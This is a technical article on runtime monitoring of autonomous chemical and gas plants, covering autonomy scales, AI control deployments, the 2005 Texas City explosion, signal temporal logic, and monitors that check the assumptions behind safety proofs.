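# Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Industrial Plants

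## What an autonomous plant is and why it must be monitored while it runs

An autonomous industrial plant is a chemical, gas or similar process plant, or one unit of it, in which software makes operating decisions without a person approving each one. Runtime monitoring means checking, while the plant runs, whether it is behaving as specified. Process plants have had automatic control for decades, but since 2022 a few companies have let trained software do work that operators used to do by hand, such as adjusting a valve that ordinary controllers handled badly. Suppliers now also sell systems meant to deal with failing equipment.

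Engineers test an autonomous plant's software before they connect it to the plant, usually in a simulator. These tests cover only the plant as it was at the time and the faults the engineers thought to include, so monitoring has to cover later changes to the plant and the faults that the tests left out.

### The layers of a process plant

A distillation column illustrates how the layers fit together. It separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the mixture through a heat exchanger at the base, called the reboiler. The component that boils more easily rises as vapour, which cooling water condenses in a second heat exchanger at the top, called the condenser. The condensed liquid leaves as distillate, and the remaining liquid leaves from the base as bottoms.

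Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a plant with such a column to test AI agents, which are systems built on language models that propose or take operating actions. The worked calculations use a simplified version of their column. It takes in 100 kmol/h of a mixture of acetone and isopropanol (a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules) and sends out 73 kmol/h as distillate and 27 kmol/h as bottoms. Its normal pressure is 1.0 bar, its upper operating limit is 1.12 bar, and its emergency shutdown acts at 1.35 bar. The original plant is hypothetical, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose its shutdown settings for the benchmark without a formal hazard study, so these numbers are suitable only for the worked calculations.

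Sensors, valves, pumps and similar equipment form the lowest layer. Every layer above relies on the sensors' readings and can affect the process only through equipment such as the valves and pumps, so a fault in the lowest layer reaches all the others at once.

Next comes the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary controllers that hold the plant steady. Each one compares a measurement with a setpoint, the value at which the loop tries to hold a temperature, pressure, level or flow, and moves a valve to close the gap. All eight loops in the simulated plant follow the same common rule:

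$$u = b + K_p e + I$$

Here $u$ is the controller's output, such as a valve position, and $b$ is its normal value. The error $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, $K_p$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error, and $I$ is a term that keeps growing while the error lasts. The column's pressure loop has a $K_p$ of −4.5, so a pressure 0.02 bar above the setpoint immediately opens the cooling-water valve by 9 percentage points. The $I$ term then keeps opening the valve until the pressure returns to the setpoint.

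Many plants add optimising control, which adjusts several setpoints together. Its best-known form, model predictive control, uses a model of the process to forecast the effects of possible adjustments and selects the most profitable ones that stay within the limits. The AI layer, which is newer, may contain a learned controller, trained on data or in a simulator, or an AI agent. This layer only advises the operator in some installations, but in others it changes setpoints or drives valves directly.

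Alarms run alongside these layers. An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold, but somebody still has to work out the cause and choose a response. The safety instrumented system (SIS) is an independent emergency shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the SIS automatically takes a protective action, called a trip. On the column, the high-pressure trip stops the feed and the steam and fully opens the cooling water.

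In Vyas and Mercangöz's chain of authority, the BPCS calculates a command, an operator or agent may alter it within permitted ranges, and the SIS may then override the result. The equipment comes last because its physical limits apply to every command. A vent valve that can open only a fifth of the way will open no further during a trip. Their simulated SIS works from the true state of the process, which no real SIS can do. A real SIS also depends on parts that can fail without anyone noticing until a technician tests them.

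Engineers intend the plant to run within its operating limits, which lie inside the trip limits. In the simulated plant, 1.12 bar is strictly the highest pressure setpoint that an operator or agent may request, and a permitted setpoint does not guarantee that the pressure will stay in range. The example column also uses 1.12 bar as the limit on the pressure itself.

The time these margins allow depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if no protective action follows. Suppose the condenser fails, the pressure climbs by a steady 0.05 bar a minute, and the equipment would rupture at 2.0 bar. (The rate and the rupture pressure are invented.) The pressure passes the operating limit of 1.12 bar after 2.4 minutes, the trip point of 1.35 bar after 7 minutes, and the rupture pressure after 20 minutes. The process safety time is therefore 20 minutes,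 and the trip has the last 13 to work. A monitor that reports the fault at the operating limit leaves 4.6 minutes to prevent a shutdown. A monitor that takes ten minutes reports the fault three minutes after the trip.

### Automation and autonomy

Sales literature uses "autonomous" more loosely than engineering does. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* distinguishes autonomy from automation by who is responsible. In an automated operation, people must still carry out tasks between the automatic ones and answer for the whole operation, whereas in a fully autonomous one the system is responsible for everything from start-up to shutdown, including safety. This test is awkward because regulators cannot hold a program accountable, so it is easier to ask which decisions take effect without anyone's approval.

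The process industry's main scale of plant autonomy comes from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, which published it in 2020 and notes that different units of one plant are likely to be at different levels. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* summarizes the levels. The descriptions are general, and a working group of plant users made the top three more precise. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, a paper by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, engineers from Cargill, Nobian and Shell, presents the group's results.

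| Level | ARC's description | The plant users' refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | People make all decisions and perform all functions | |
| 1, operations assistance | Basic automation supports human decisions | |
| 2, regulatory automation | Control loops hold process variables | |
| 3, advanced regulatory | Automation recognises defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits | Selected units are semi-autonomous; people step in outside defined conditions |
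| 4, select autonomy | Systems make certain decisions themselves, such as switching to a standby pump, and notify operators | Selected units run autonomously between planned shutdowns |
| 5, full autonomy | Plants largely direct themselves | All units run autonomously between planned shutdowns, with no unexpected stops from equipment breakdown |

Litjens and colleagues illustrate the move from level 2 to level 5 with an example. A plant on traditional control reaches level 3 by adding model predictive control. It reaches level 4 when the control system can recognise whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down and respond accordingly. To reach level 5, it needs fallback strategies for the failure of key instruments, such as automatically switching to a backup sensor, so that it can keep running until its next planned shutdown. These strategies require the failure to be detected,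 so on this account full autonomy includes monitoring.

NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, suggested another scale, with three levels, in 2016. ABB, an automation supplier, has proposed six levels, ordered by the scope of the automated task and the role left to the human. None of these scales measures how well a plant checks itself.

They also don't show where the industry stands. In a survey of 400 executives that Schneider Electric published in March 2026, energy and chemical companies rated themselves 3.52 out of 5 on average, Chemical Processing reports. The same article quotes the head of an industrial software firm, who says many of its customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies. Schneider sells automation and the executives were rating their own companies, so the survey is weak evidence about control rooms, and individual installations are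 a better guide.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals derived from four-carbon hydrocarbons, announced in November 2026 that it had put AI-based process models into live operation at Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing, the models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds as the feedstock changes. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. On a column that separates 1-butene, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the model in late 2024, and the product stayed within specification. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Automatic transfer of the results to the control system is still in development, so the models only provide recommendations for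 now.

A pilot that Evonik and Imubit (2026) began in Singapore in April is of the same kind. It runs in open loop, meaning that the software's output goes to people, not to valves. Software often starts by giving advice and is allowed to act later. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* describes Evonik's plan, with Siemens, to activate new functions in advisory mode and later let them act within defined safety boundaries.

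The control-system maker Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that several of its AI agents directly control the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents are controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method that improves a rule for acting by trial and reward; they are not language models. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive the gases off again. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the controllers in a simulator, and extended their control over the unit in three phases. The plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed in place, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*.

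In its initial results, the supplier reported savings of 10–15% of amine and steam and around 5% of power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement gives no baseline period. The results are still plausible, because a learned controller from the same family has run a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan since 2022, and the owner has kept it in routine use.

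Honeywell's system for Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. In June 2025 the two companies set out to deliver what Honeywell (2025) called the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. In January 2026 Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept in live production at its Ruwais complex, but it gave only potential gains, of up to 20% higher efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs. Honeywell (2026) launched the product, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 and described it as a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions". Neither company has said which decisions the software could carry out at Ruwais without an operator's consent.

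Honeywell's own staff were more specific at a users' conference that month. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), the company's user experience director explains that the system detects a problem, proposes a response and makes the changes that the user approves. The user can pause it and review its intentions, and "the operator is still in control". Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) adds that the system can also act in closed loop, for instance by replacing the value from a drifting sensor with a calculated one. The software uses only responses that process experts have verified in advance. It carries out most of them with an operator's agreement and a few without, which falls well short of a plant that runs itself. Borouge's claim to the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations also seems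 questionable, because AI had already been controlling a butadiene column for years.

As of late 2026, AI acts on the process by itself in some units, or parts of units, within plants that people still supervise. No public evidence shows a whole chemical plant operating at level 5.

### Why approval before start-up is not enough

Good control hides equipment wear by compensating for it. In one test on the simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 K warmer. The column pressure moved by no more than 0.011 bar, because the pressure controller opened the cooling-water valve from about 60% to 69%. If the condenser slowly fouled, the pressure would likewise stay nearly flat while the valve gradually opened. Nothing would cross a limit until the valve was fully open. The controller could then no longer compensate, and the pressure would rise quickly. A commissioning test could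 not reveal this fouling, because the condenser would still be clean.

Feeds change too. Evonik Oxeno built its models because the composition of its feedstock varies, and Engineer Live mentions varying feed composition as one of the difficulties of acid gas removal. A model fitted to last year's feed can be wrong about this year's even if its code hasn't changed.

A failing sensor can give readings that look normal. If it freezes, for example, its reading stays steady. Control Global reports that Honeywell's system includes a component for sensors that freeze or drift while their readings stay within the permitted range, since ordinary alarms miss them. These faults can disturb the plant itself, because a controller acts on the readings. In one of the simulated plant's faults, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The pressure controller closes the vent to correct the low reading, which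 drives the true pressure up towards the trip point.

People also change the software after it has been approved. ENEOS and Yokogawa refined their AI control model during a maintenance shutdown a few weeks after the first trial, according to Chemical Processing. This was sensible engineering, but the version that went on to run the column was not the one that had passed the trial. Honeywell has separated its AI layer from the core control system so that it can release new AI functions more often. This protects the controllers underneath, but the AI layer, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict, changes more often as a result.

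A learned controller is trained on a finite set of situations, mostly simulated, and nobody has established what it will do outside them. Yokogawa defines its technology as able to handle situations it has not previously encountered "to a certain extent". Tests before start-up cannot determine that extent, because they cover only situations the testers thought of.

Automation also removes people whose routine adjustments doubled as inspections. An operator who trims a valve several times a shift soon learns that it has begun to stick, or that the column needs more steam than it did last month. Nobody designed this as a safety check, and no procedure lists it. Yokogawa rightly reports the drop in manual intervention at Fadhili as a benefit, but during each intervention somebody also looked closely at the unit. More than a third of the cement customers of alcemy, a German AI supplier, run its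 software in closed loop. International Cement Review's *alcemy shifts AI strategy towards autonomous cement production* reports its chief executive as saying that people there instead clean the data and make sure the boundaries are right.

A plant that removes the operator's adjustments also loses the informal checks that came with them, and it has fewer checks than before unless it replaces them. Those informal checks may never have been much good. Honeywell's Colin Hams makes roughly this case in Control Global's preview, saying that during a start-up or an upset, operators can actively follow only three to five items, even with hundreds on the screens. Hams has a product to sell, but his point is fair. It is a reason to replace the lost checks with better ones.

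### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. It is the best-documented case of a plant whose readings did not show its true condition. The sequence below follows the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), in which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute.

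The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower that operators were restarting after a month of maintenance. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the base and could not measure levels above about nine feet. The tower had two high-level alarms. One used the transmitter's reading and sounded at 7.6 feet; the other was a separate, hardwired switch that should have sounded at 7.9 feet.

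The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed active for the rest of the morning. The hardwired alarm never sounded, and nobody noticed. When the operator stopped filling, the transmitter read 99%, or just under 9 feet, but the true level was about 13 feet.

After a misunderstanding about which product the storage tanks could take, the day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 with the outlet valve at the base closed, so none of the feed going in could drain out. The operators lit the furnace, and as the liquid warmed, the transmitter's reading began to fall.

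| Time | Level on the instrument (ft) | Actual level (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The board operator found the falling reading reassuring, since the level normally dropped as the tower heated, and took the second alarm's silence as confirmation. Shortly before 1 p.m. the crew got liquid flowing out of the base. This at first made matters worse, because the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and heated the incoming feed, and the contents of the tower expanded. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into the vapour line. Three relief valves opened and sent nearly 52,000 gallons towards a drum too small to hold it. Flammable liquid erupted from the drum's stack, and the vapour cloud ignited at 1:20. All of those killed were contractors in or near trailers beside the unit.

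Comparing flow in with flow out would have exposed the problem. At 10:10 the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, since the valve was shut and the true outflow was probably zero. Even using that reading, the net gain was 15,900 barrels a day, or about 27,800 gallons an hour. The tower held 154,800 gallons over its 170 feet, about 910 gallons to the foot, so the level had to be rising by some 30 feet an hour, enough to cross the level transmitter's entire five-foot span in ten minutes. The transmitter instead showed a slow decline for hours, so it had to be wrong. With an outflow of zero, the same calculation gives a rise of 38 feet an hour, which would take the level from 13 feet at 9:51 to about 67 feet at 11:16, the level that the investigators later calculated.

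Nobody did this calculation. The flow in and the flow out appeared on separate screens, the control system did not calculate a balance, and the start-up procedure did not require one. British investigators had recommended displays that show this balance in 1997, after a refinery explosion at Milford Haven with a similar background.

The operators ran most of this start-up by hand, with the outlet valve in manual mode, and no AI was involved. The accident is therefore not evidence that AI control is dangerous, or that it would have been safer. But a learned controller could face the same situation as the operators, with one false reading and a failed backup. If it had controlled the level using the same transmitter, it would have received the same falling reading and would normally have responded by keeping the outlet closed. For both operators and controllers, the remedy is to compare the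 reading with other measurements that are physically related to it.

The deeper causes carry over less directly. Operators had reported the level transmitter as faulty before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years. A supervisor stopped the alarm tests for lack of time, then initialled the form as though they were complete. In the 19 start-ups up to and including this one, the tower had spent more than 50 hours with its high-level alarm active, so the alarm that did work no longer served as a warning. The CSB traced much of this to cost-cutting and production pressure. A flow balance on the screen would probably have prevented the accident, but it would not have repaired the transmitter, and a company that ignored the level alarm could have ignored the flow balance too. The tower also lacked an automatic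 high-level trip, which would have stopped the feed whatever the crew believed.

In the example column, 100 kmol/h enters and two streams of 73 and 27 kmol/h leave, so the balance is zero. If the bottoms valve sticks shut and the rest of the column carries on unchanged, material accumulates in the base at 27 kmol/h, whatever the level instrument shows. A reboiler that starts with 30 kmol then reaches its high-level trip, 51.8 kmol in the simulated plant, after about 48 minutes.

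## Stating the intended behaviour in terms a monitor can check

A computer cannot test whether a plant "works as intended", so before anyone can build a monitor, engineers have to break that general intention down into statements that the plant's data can confirm or contradict. One such statement is that the flow out of a tower matches the flow in. Checking this at Texas City would have exposed the false level reading.

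### From the hazard study to a list of rules

Most of the material already exists in documents that a plant needs for other reasons. The most useful is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators works through the plant's drawings one section at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and level. For each combination that could plausibly occur, the team records its causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

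For the top of the example column, "more pressure" might produce an entry with loss of cooling water as the cause, a rupture as the consequence and the high-pressure trip as the safeguard. Each part gives the monitor something to check. The consequence gives a limit on the pressure. The cause gives earlier signs of trouble, such as a falling flow of cooling water or a pressure that climbs too fast. The safeguard gives the condition that the trip must be in service whenever the column is running.

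Design documents add the ranges that the equipment can withstand, the product specification adds limits on purity, and the operating procedures add the order in which things must happen. A short list for the column might look like this:

| Source | Rule | Type | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard study | The pressure is always below 1.35 bar | Limit | All |
| Hazard study | The pressure rises by less than 0.03 bar a minute | Rate of change | Steady running |
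| Design and operating limits | Any excursion above 1.12 bar ends within 10 minutes | Limit with a deadline | Steady running |
| Product specification | The distillate is at least 93% acetone, averaged over an hour | Limit on an average | Steady running |
| Operating procedure | The steam valve stays shut until the reboiler holds 18 kmol, which it does within 60 minutes | Sequence | Start-up |
| Conservation of mass | Flow in minus flow out equals the change in contents | Balance, mainly a test of the instruments | All |

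The rate limit, the purity and the 60 minutes are invented. The ten minutes have some basis, because in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests the pressure loop settled 8.5 minutes after a step change in its setpoint. A healthy loop should therefore be able to bring the pressure back within ten minutes.

Each rule must specify the operating modes in which it applies. An empty column has no reboiler level to protect, and the pressure of a column that is cooling down will fall below its normal range. If the same limits apply in every mode, either the monitor raises alarms throughout every start-up, or engineers widen the limits until they are useless in steady running. The monitor should determine the mode from measurements, such as feed and steam flow, rather than from a label set by the AI, because a wrong label would switch off rules that should apply.

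Ordinary language also leaves gaps. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues) attributes part of the difficulty of writing such requirements to the many features that can describe a signal's behaviour. It is unclear, for example, whether one reading of 1.121 bar starts an "excursion", or whether a ten-second dip ends it. Alarm designers resolve this with hysteresis. A high alarm in the simulated plant turns on at its threshold but clears only after the measurement has dropped a set distance below it. Monitoring rules need the same precision, which engineers have to supply when they write the rules in a formal language.

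### Signal temporal logic and the margin of a rule

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how measurements should behave over time. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the pressure is at most 1.12 bar", which engineers can join with "and", "or" and "not". Three operators add time:

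- *Always*, $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: the condition $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ minutes from now.
- *Eventually*, $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that window.
- *Until*, $\varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\;\psi$: $\psi$ comes true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi$ holds up to then.

With $p$ for the pressure in bar, $s$ for the opening of the steam valve and $M$ for the contents of the reboiler in kmol, three of the column's rules become:

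$$\Box\,(p < 1.35)$$

$$\Box\,\big(p > 1.12 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]}\; p \le 1.12\big)$$

$$(s = 0)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,60]}\;(M \ge 18)$$

The operators can also nest. Maler and Nickovic's later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, includes a rule that a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. The column's excursion rule sets no minimum duration, so a brief dip satisfies it.

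A plain true-or-false verdict treats a pressure of 1.13 bar and one of 1.34 bar as the same failure. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, instead calculate a robustness $\rho$, the margin by which the plant keeps or breaks a rule. A positive number means that the rule holds and a negative one that it fails. For the comparison $p \le c$ the margin is simply $c - p$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough to keep it. "Until" combines the two:

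$$\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\;\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)$$

For each moment $t'$ at which $\psi$ might have come true, the formula takes the smaller of $\psi$'s margin at $t'$ and $\varphi$'s smallest margin before $t'$. Its value is the largest of these results.

Suppose the column's pressure, read every five minutes, is 1.02, 1.15, 1.20, 1.14 and 1.06 bar.

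| Minute | Pressure (bar) | Margin to 1.35 | Margin to 1.12 | Best margin to 1.12 in the next 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 1.14 | 0.21 | −0.02 | at least 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.06 | at least 0.06 |

The margin for "always below 1.35" is the smallest number in the third column, so the rule holds by 0.15 bar. The margin for the excursion rule is the smallest number in the last column, and that rule fails by 0.02 bar. It fails because the pressure was above 1.12 bar at minute 5 and fell no lower than 1.14 bar in the following ten minutes.

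The margin also shows how much measurement error is possible without changing a verdict. Restating an earlier result by Fainekos and Pappas, Donzé and Maler show that a verdict stays the same as long as the error in every compared quantity is smaller than the size of the margin. Any pressure error below 0.15 bar would leave the verdict on the trip limit unchanged, but a much smaller error could change the verdict on the excursion. If the reading at minute 15 was 0.02 bar too high, the true pressure was 1.12 bar and the column kept the rule. Operators whose pressure transmitter is accurate only to within 0.03 bar cannot tell whether the column broke the rule.

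The column's violation can be measured in time as well as in pressure. Donzé and Maler's algorithm works on readings joined by straight lines, which show that the pressure stayed above 1.12 bar for about 12.4 minutes, 2.4 minutes longer than allowed. Their second measure, time robustness, is how far events could shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. An operator needs both numbers, because a pressure that returns slightly late calls for a different response from one that does not return at all.

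Margins in different units need scaling before they can be compared. If a reboiler normally holds 30 kmol and now holds 45 kmol, 6.8 kmol below its high-level trip, 31% of the distance between normal and the trip remains. The 0.15 bar pressure margin is proportionally larger, at 43%, even though 0.15 is the smaller number.

### Rules that a monitor can decide in time

The calculation above used the whole record, but a monitor has only the readings received so far. At minute 10 it has readings of 1.15 and 1.20 bar. The column has not yet broken the excursion rule, because the pressure could still return to 1.12 bar by minute 15. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes monitors that return a third verdict, "unknown", in this situation.

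*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives the operator more information by calculating the range of margins that the finished record could still produce. For the excursion seen at minute 5, the range at minute 10 starts at −0.03 bar, because the rule counts the best margin in the window and the column has already reached that value. The top of the range depends on how far the pressure could fall in the next five minutes. The verdict is undecided because the range includes both positive and negative numbers. At minute 15 the last reading in the window arrives, the range shrinks to −0.02 bar, and the verdict becomes false, which the recovery to 1.06 bar at minute 20 cannot change.

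For some rules, a monitor can never give one of the two verdicts. After twenty minutes of good readings, the rule "always below 1.35" holds for the record, but it remains undecided for a column that keeps running, because a later reading could violate it. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) states the general result that a monitor can find a safety property ("something bad never happens") only violated or undecided, and a co-safety property ("something good eventually happens") only satisfied or undecided. If a start-up procedure requires only that the column reach 1.0 bar at some point, no monitor can ever report a failure, because the column might still get there.

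*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that rules of both these forms are monitorable, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the rule has been kept or broken. The excursion rule would fail this test without its ten-minute deadline. If it required only that every excursion end eventually, any record, however long, would be compatible with both success and failure.

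A deadline can also be too late. For rules of this kind, *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) considers the time before which a monitor can return only "inconclusive". For the excursion rule, that is ten minutes after the pressure crosses 1.12 bar. In the earlier example of a failed condenser, the pressure crossed 1.12 bar after 2.4 minutes, so the monitor would return a verdict on the excursion rule at 12.4 minutes, more than five minutes after the trip. The pressure was climbing by 0.05 bar a minute, so it would break the rate rule, which is checked every minute, at minute 1.

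The rate rule is fast but sensitive to noise. If one reading is 0.01 bar too low and the next 0.01 bar too high, the rate calculated over one minute is wrong by 0.02 bar a minute, which is two-thirds of the limit. Over five minutes, the same errors change the rate by only 0.004 bar a minute. It therefore makes sense to run rules of different speeds side by side and to compare the earliest time each can reach a verdict with the process safety time.

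### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

For some controllers, engineers can prove mathematically before start-up that a rule will never be broken. The proof is about a model of the plant, so it applies to the real plant only as far as the model matches it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and repeating the proof would not make any real car safer.

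Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out what to monitor so that a proof carries over to the real system. Their example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres. A controller chooses the net inflow $f$, between −1 and 1 litre a second, and chooses again at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The proof shows that a tank with level $x$ will never overflow as long as every choice satisfies:

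$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

Even if the controller keeps the highest permitted flow for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds, the level only just reaches $m$.

Mitsch and Platzer's method derives three monitors from the model. None of them checks the safety limit itself, $x \le m$, because once the level $x$ exceeds the capacity $m$, the tank has already overflowed. Suppose the tank holds 99 of its 100 litres, the controller acts every 2 seconds, and engineers allow for an unexplained inflow or outflow of up to 0.1 litres a second.

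The controller monitor compares each command with the formula, which here permits at most 0.5 litres a second, so it rejects a command of 0.6. The prediction monitor also accounts for the worst disturbance, here another 0.1 litres a second. It rejects a command of 0.45, which satisfies the formula, because with the disturbance the level could reach 100.1 litres.

The model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. After two seconds at 0.2 litres a second, the level should be 99.4 litres, or between 99.2 and 99.6 with the disturbance. A reading of 99.7 means the model no longer describes the tank, perhaps because water is entering from somewhere else or the sensor is wrong. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof that it won't no longer applies. When a check by any of the three monitors fails, a fallback action that the proof covers takes over.

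Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive these conditions from a model, partly because people make mistakes doing this by hand. The monitor then only has to do arithmetic while the system runs. The guarantee still depends on the disturbance staying within its assumed bound. If the disturbance exceeds the bound, the monitor can still detect the departure at the next sample, but the fallback may come too late.

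A water tank needs only one simple equation, but the model of the example plant has 113 variables, and Vyas and Mercangöz use it for simulation, not for proofs. Monitoring assumptions is still useful there. In their condenser equation, the available cooling is proportional to the valve opening multiplied by the condenser's effectiveness. The valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully can make up for a fall in effectiveness to no less than 60% of normal. Any argument that the pressure controller will keep the column below 1.12 bar therefore assumes that effectiveness stays above that level. If the valve has to stay 80% open with the same vapour load and temperatures, effectiveness has fallen to about 75% of normal. A monitor on this assumption warns operators while the pressure is still steady and every pressure rule still holds.

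### Why a guaranteed safe AI would still need a monitor

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally.

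They also recommend monitoring the AI while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, the operator or an automatic system could disable the AI. Because switching off a controller can be dangerous, they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. A distillation column needs this backup as much as the moving car in their example, since steam and feed keep flowing after the software stops.

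The guarantee is that the plant will be safe if the world behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks whether it does. Critics object that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but a conditional guarantee still requires checking that its condition holds.

A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much depends on that condition. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps should stay safe with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With one step a minute and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, this lower bound is 99.4% for an hour, 87% for a day and 36% for a week. They suggest letting an AI run only for a limited period, after which it must stop or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewing the approval every hour helps only if something checks in the meantime that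 the model still fits the plant.

The reply answers the logical point, but the critics are right that "guarantee" is too strong a word for what the method provides. The plant's safety also depends on how quickly the monitor notices a mismatch and whether the backup works, and a proof about the AI establishes neither. Process plants are a favourable case because their physics is well understood and a model does not have to be exact to be safe. For example, a proof that assumes only that the pressure never rises faster than 0.06 bar a minute still applies when the condenser fails and the pressure rises at 0.05, without a detailed model of the failure. A more cautious assumption will be violated less often, but a very cautious one may leave the AI with little it is allowed to do.

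### Monitors for plants that sensors show only in part

Many rules concern things that no instrument measures directly, such as the condition of the condenser. *ModelPlex* originally compared known states, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extended it to systems that sensors reveal only in part. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) compares several meanings of "monitorable". Under one of them, a rule is monitorable from a given moment if further observations could still settle whether it holds, so a rule that is monitorable at the start of a run may stop being so later.

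When observations don't show whether a plant is obeying a rule, a monitor can still estimate the risk of a violation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that report the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. They use a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, and each state makes certain observations more or less likely. The probabilities of moving between states are given as ranges because they are not known exactly. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give.

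An invented example for the column shows why the ranges matter. Suppose that between 1% and 3% of the time the condenser is failing and will cause a trip, and that a sound condenser will not. High pressure appears in 90% of checks on a failing condenser and, because of ordinary disturbances, in 10% of checks on a sound one. After one high reading, the probability of a trip is 8% if the lower figure is right and 22% if the higher one is:

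$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.1}\approx0.08 \qquad \frac{0.03\times0.9}{0.03\times0.9+0.97\times0.1}\approx0.22$$

The cautious monitor reports 22%. If the alarm threshold were 15%, this monitor would raise an alarm, but one that used the lower figure would not.

Skurka and colleagues learn the ranges from simulated runs and narrow them where the monitor's estimates are too uncertain. They prove that the monitor never reports less than the ideal estimate, provided that the true system lies within the ranges. In their experiments, it was also safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same amount of data without a model of the system. But the experiments used benchmarks for autonomous systems, not chemical plants, and engineers had to supply the possible states and transitions. If they left out a way the condenser can fail, the proof would not cover it, so their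 model needs checking.

### How specifications fail

A list of rules covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. A monitor built faithfully from the start-up procedure at Texas City, for example, would not have included a flow balance. Software that makes operating decisions also creates new hazards. A hazard study done when people ran the column probably has no entry for a controller that moves several setpoints at once, every minute. If the monitor has no rule for a hazard, it raises no alarm, and the screen looks the same as it does when the plant is safe. Checking whether the plant matches its model helps because it can catch departures from the model that nobody anticipated.

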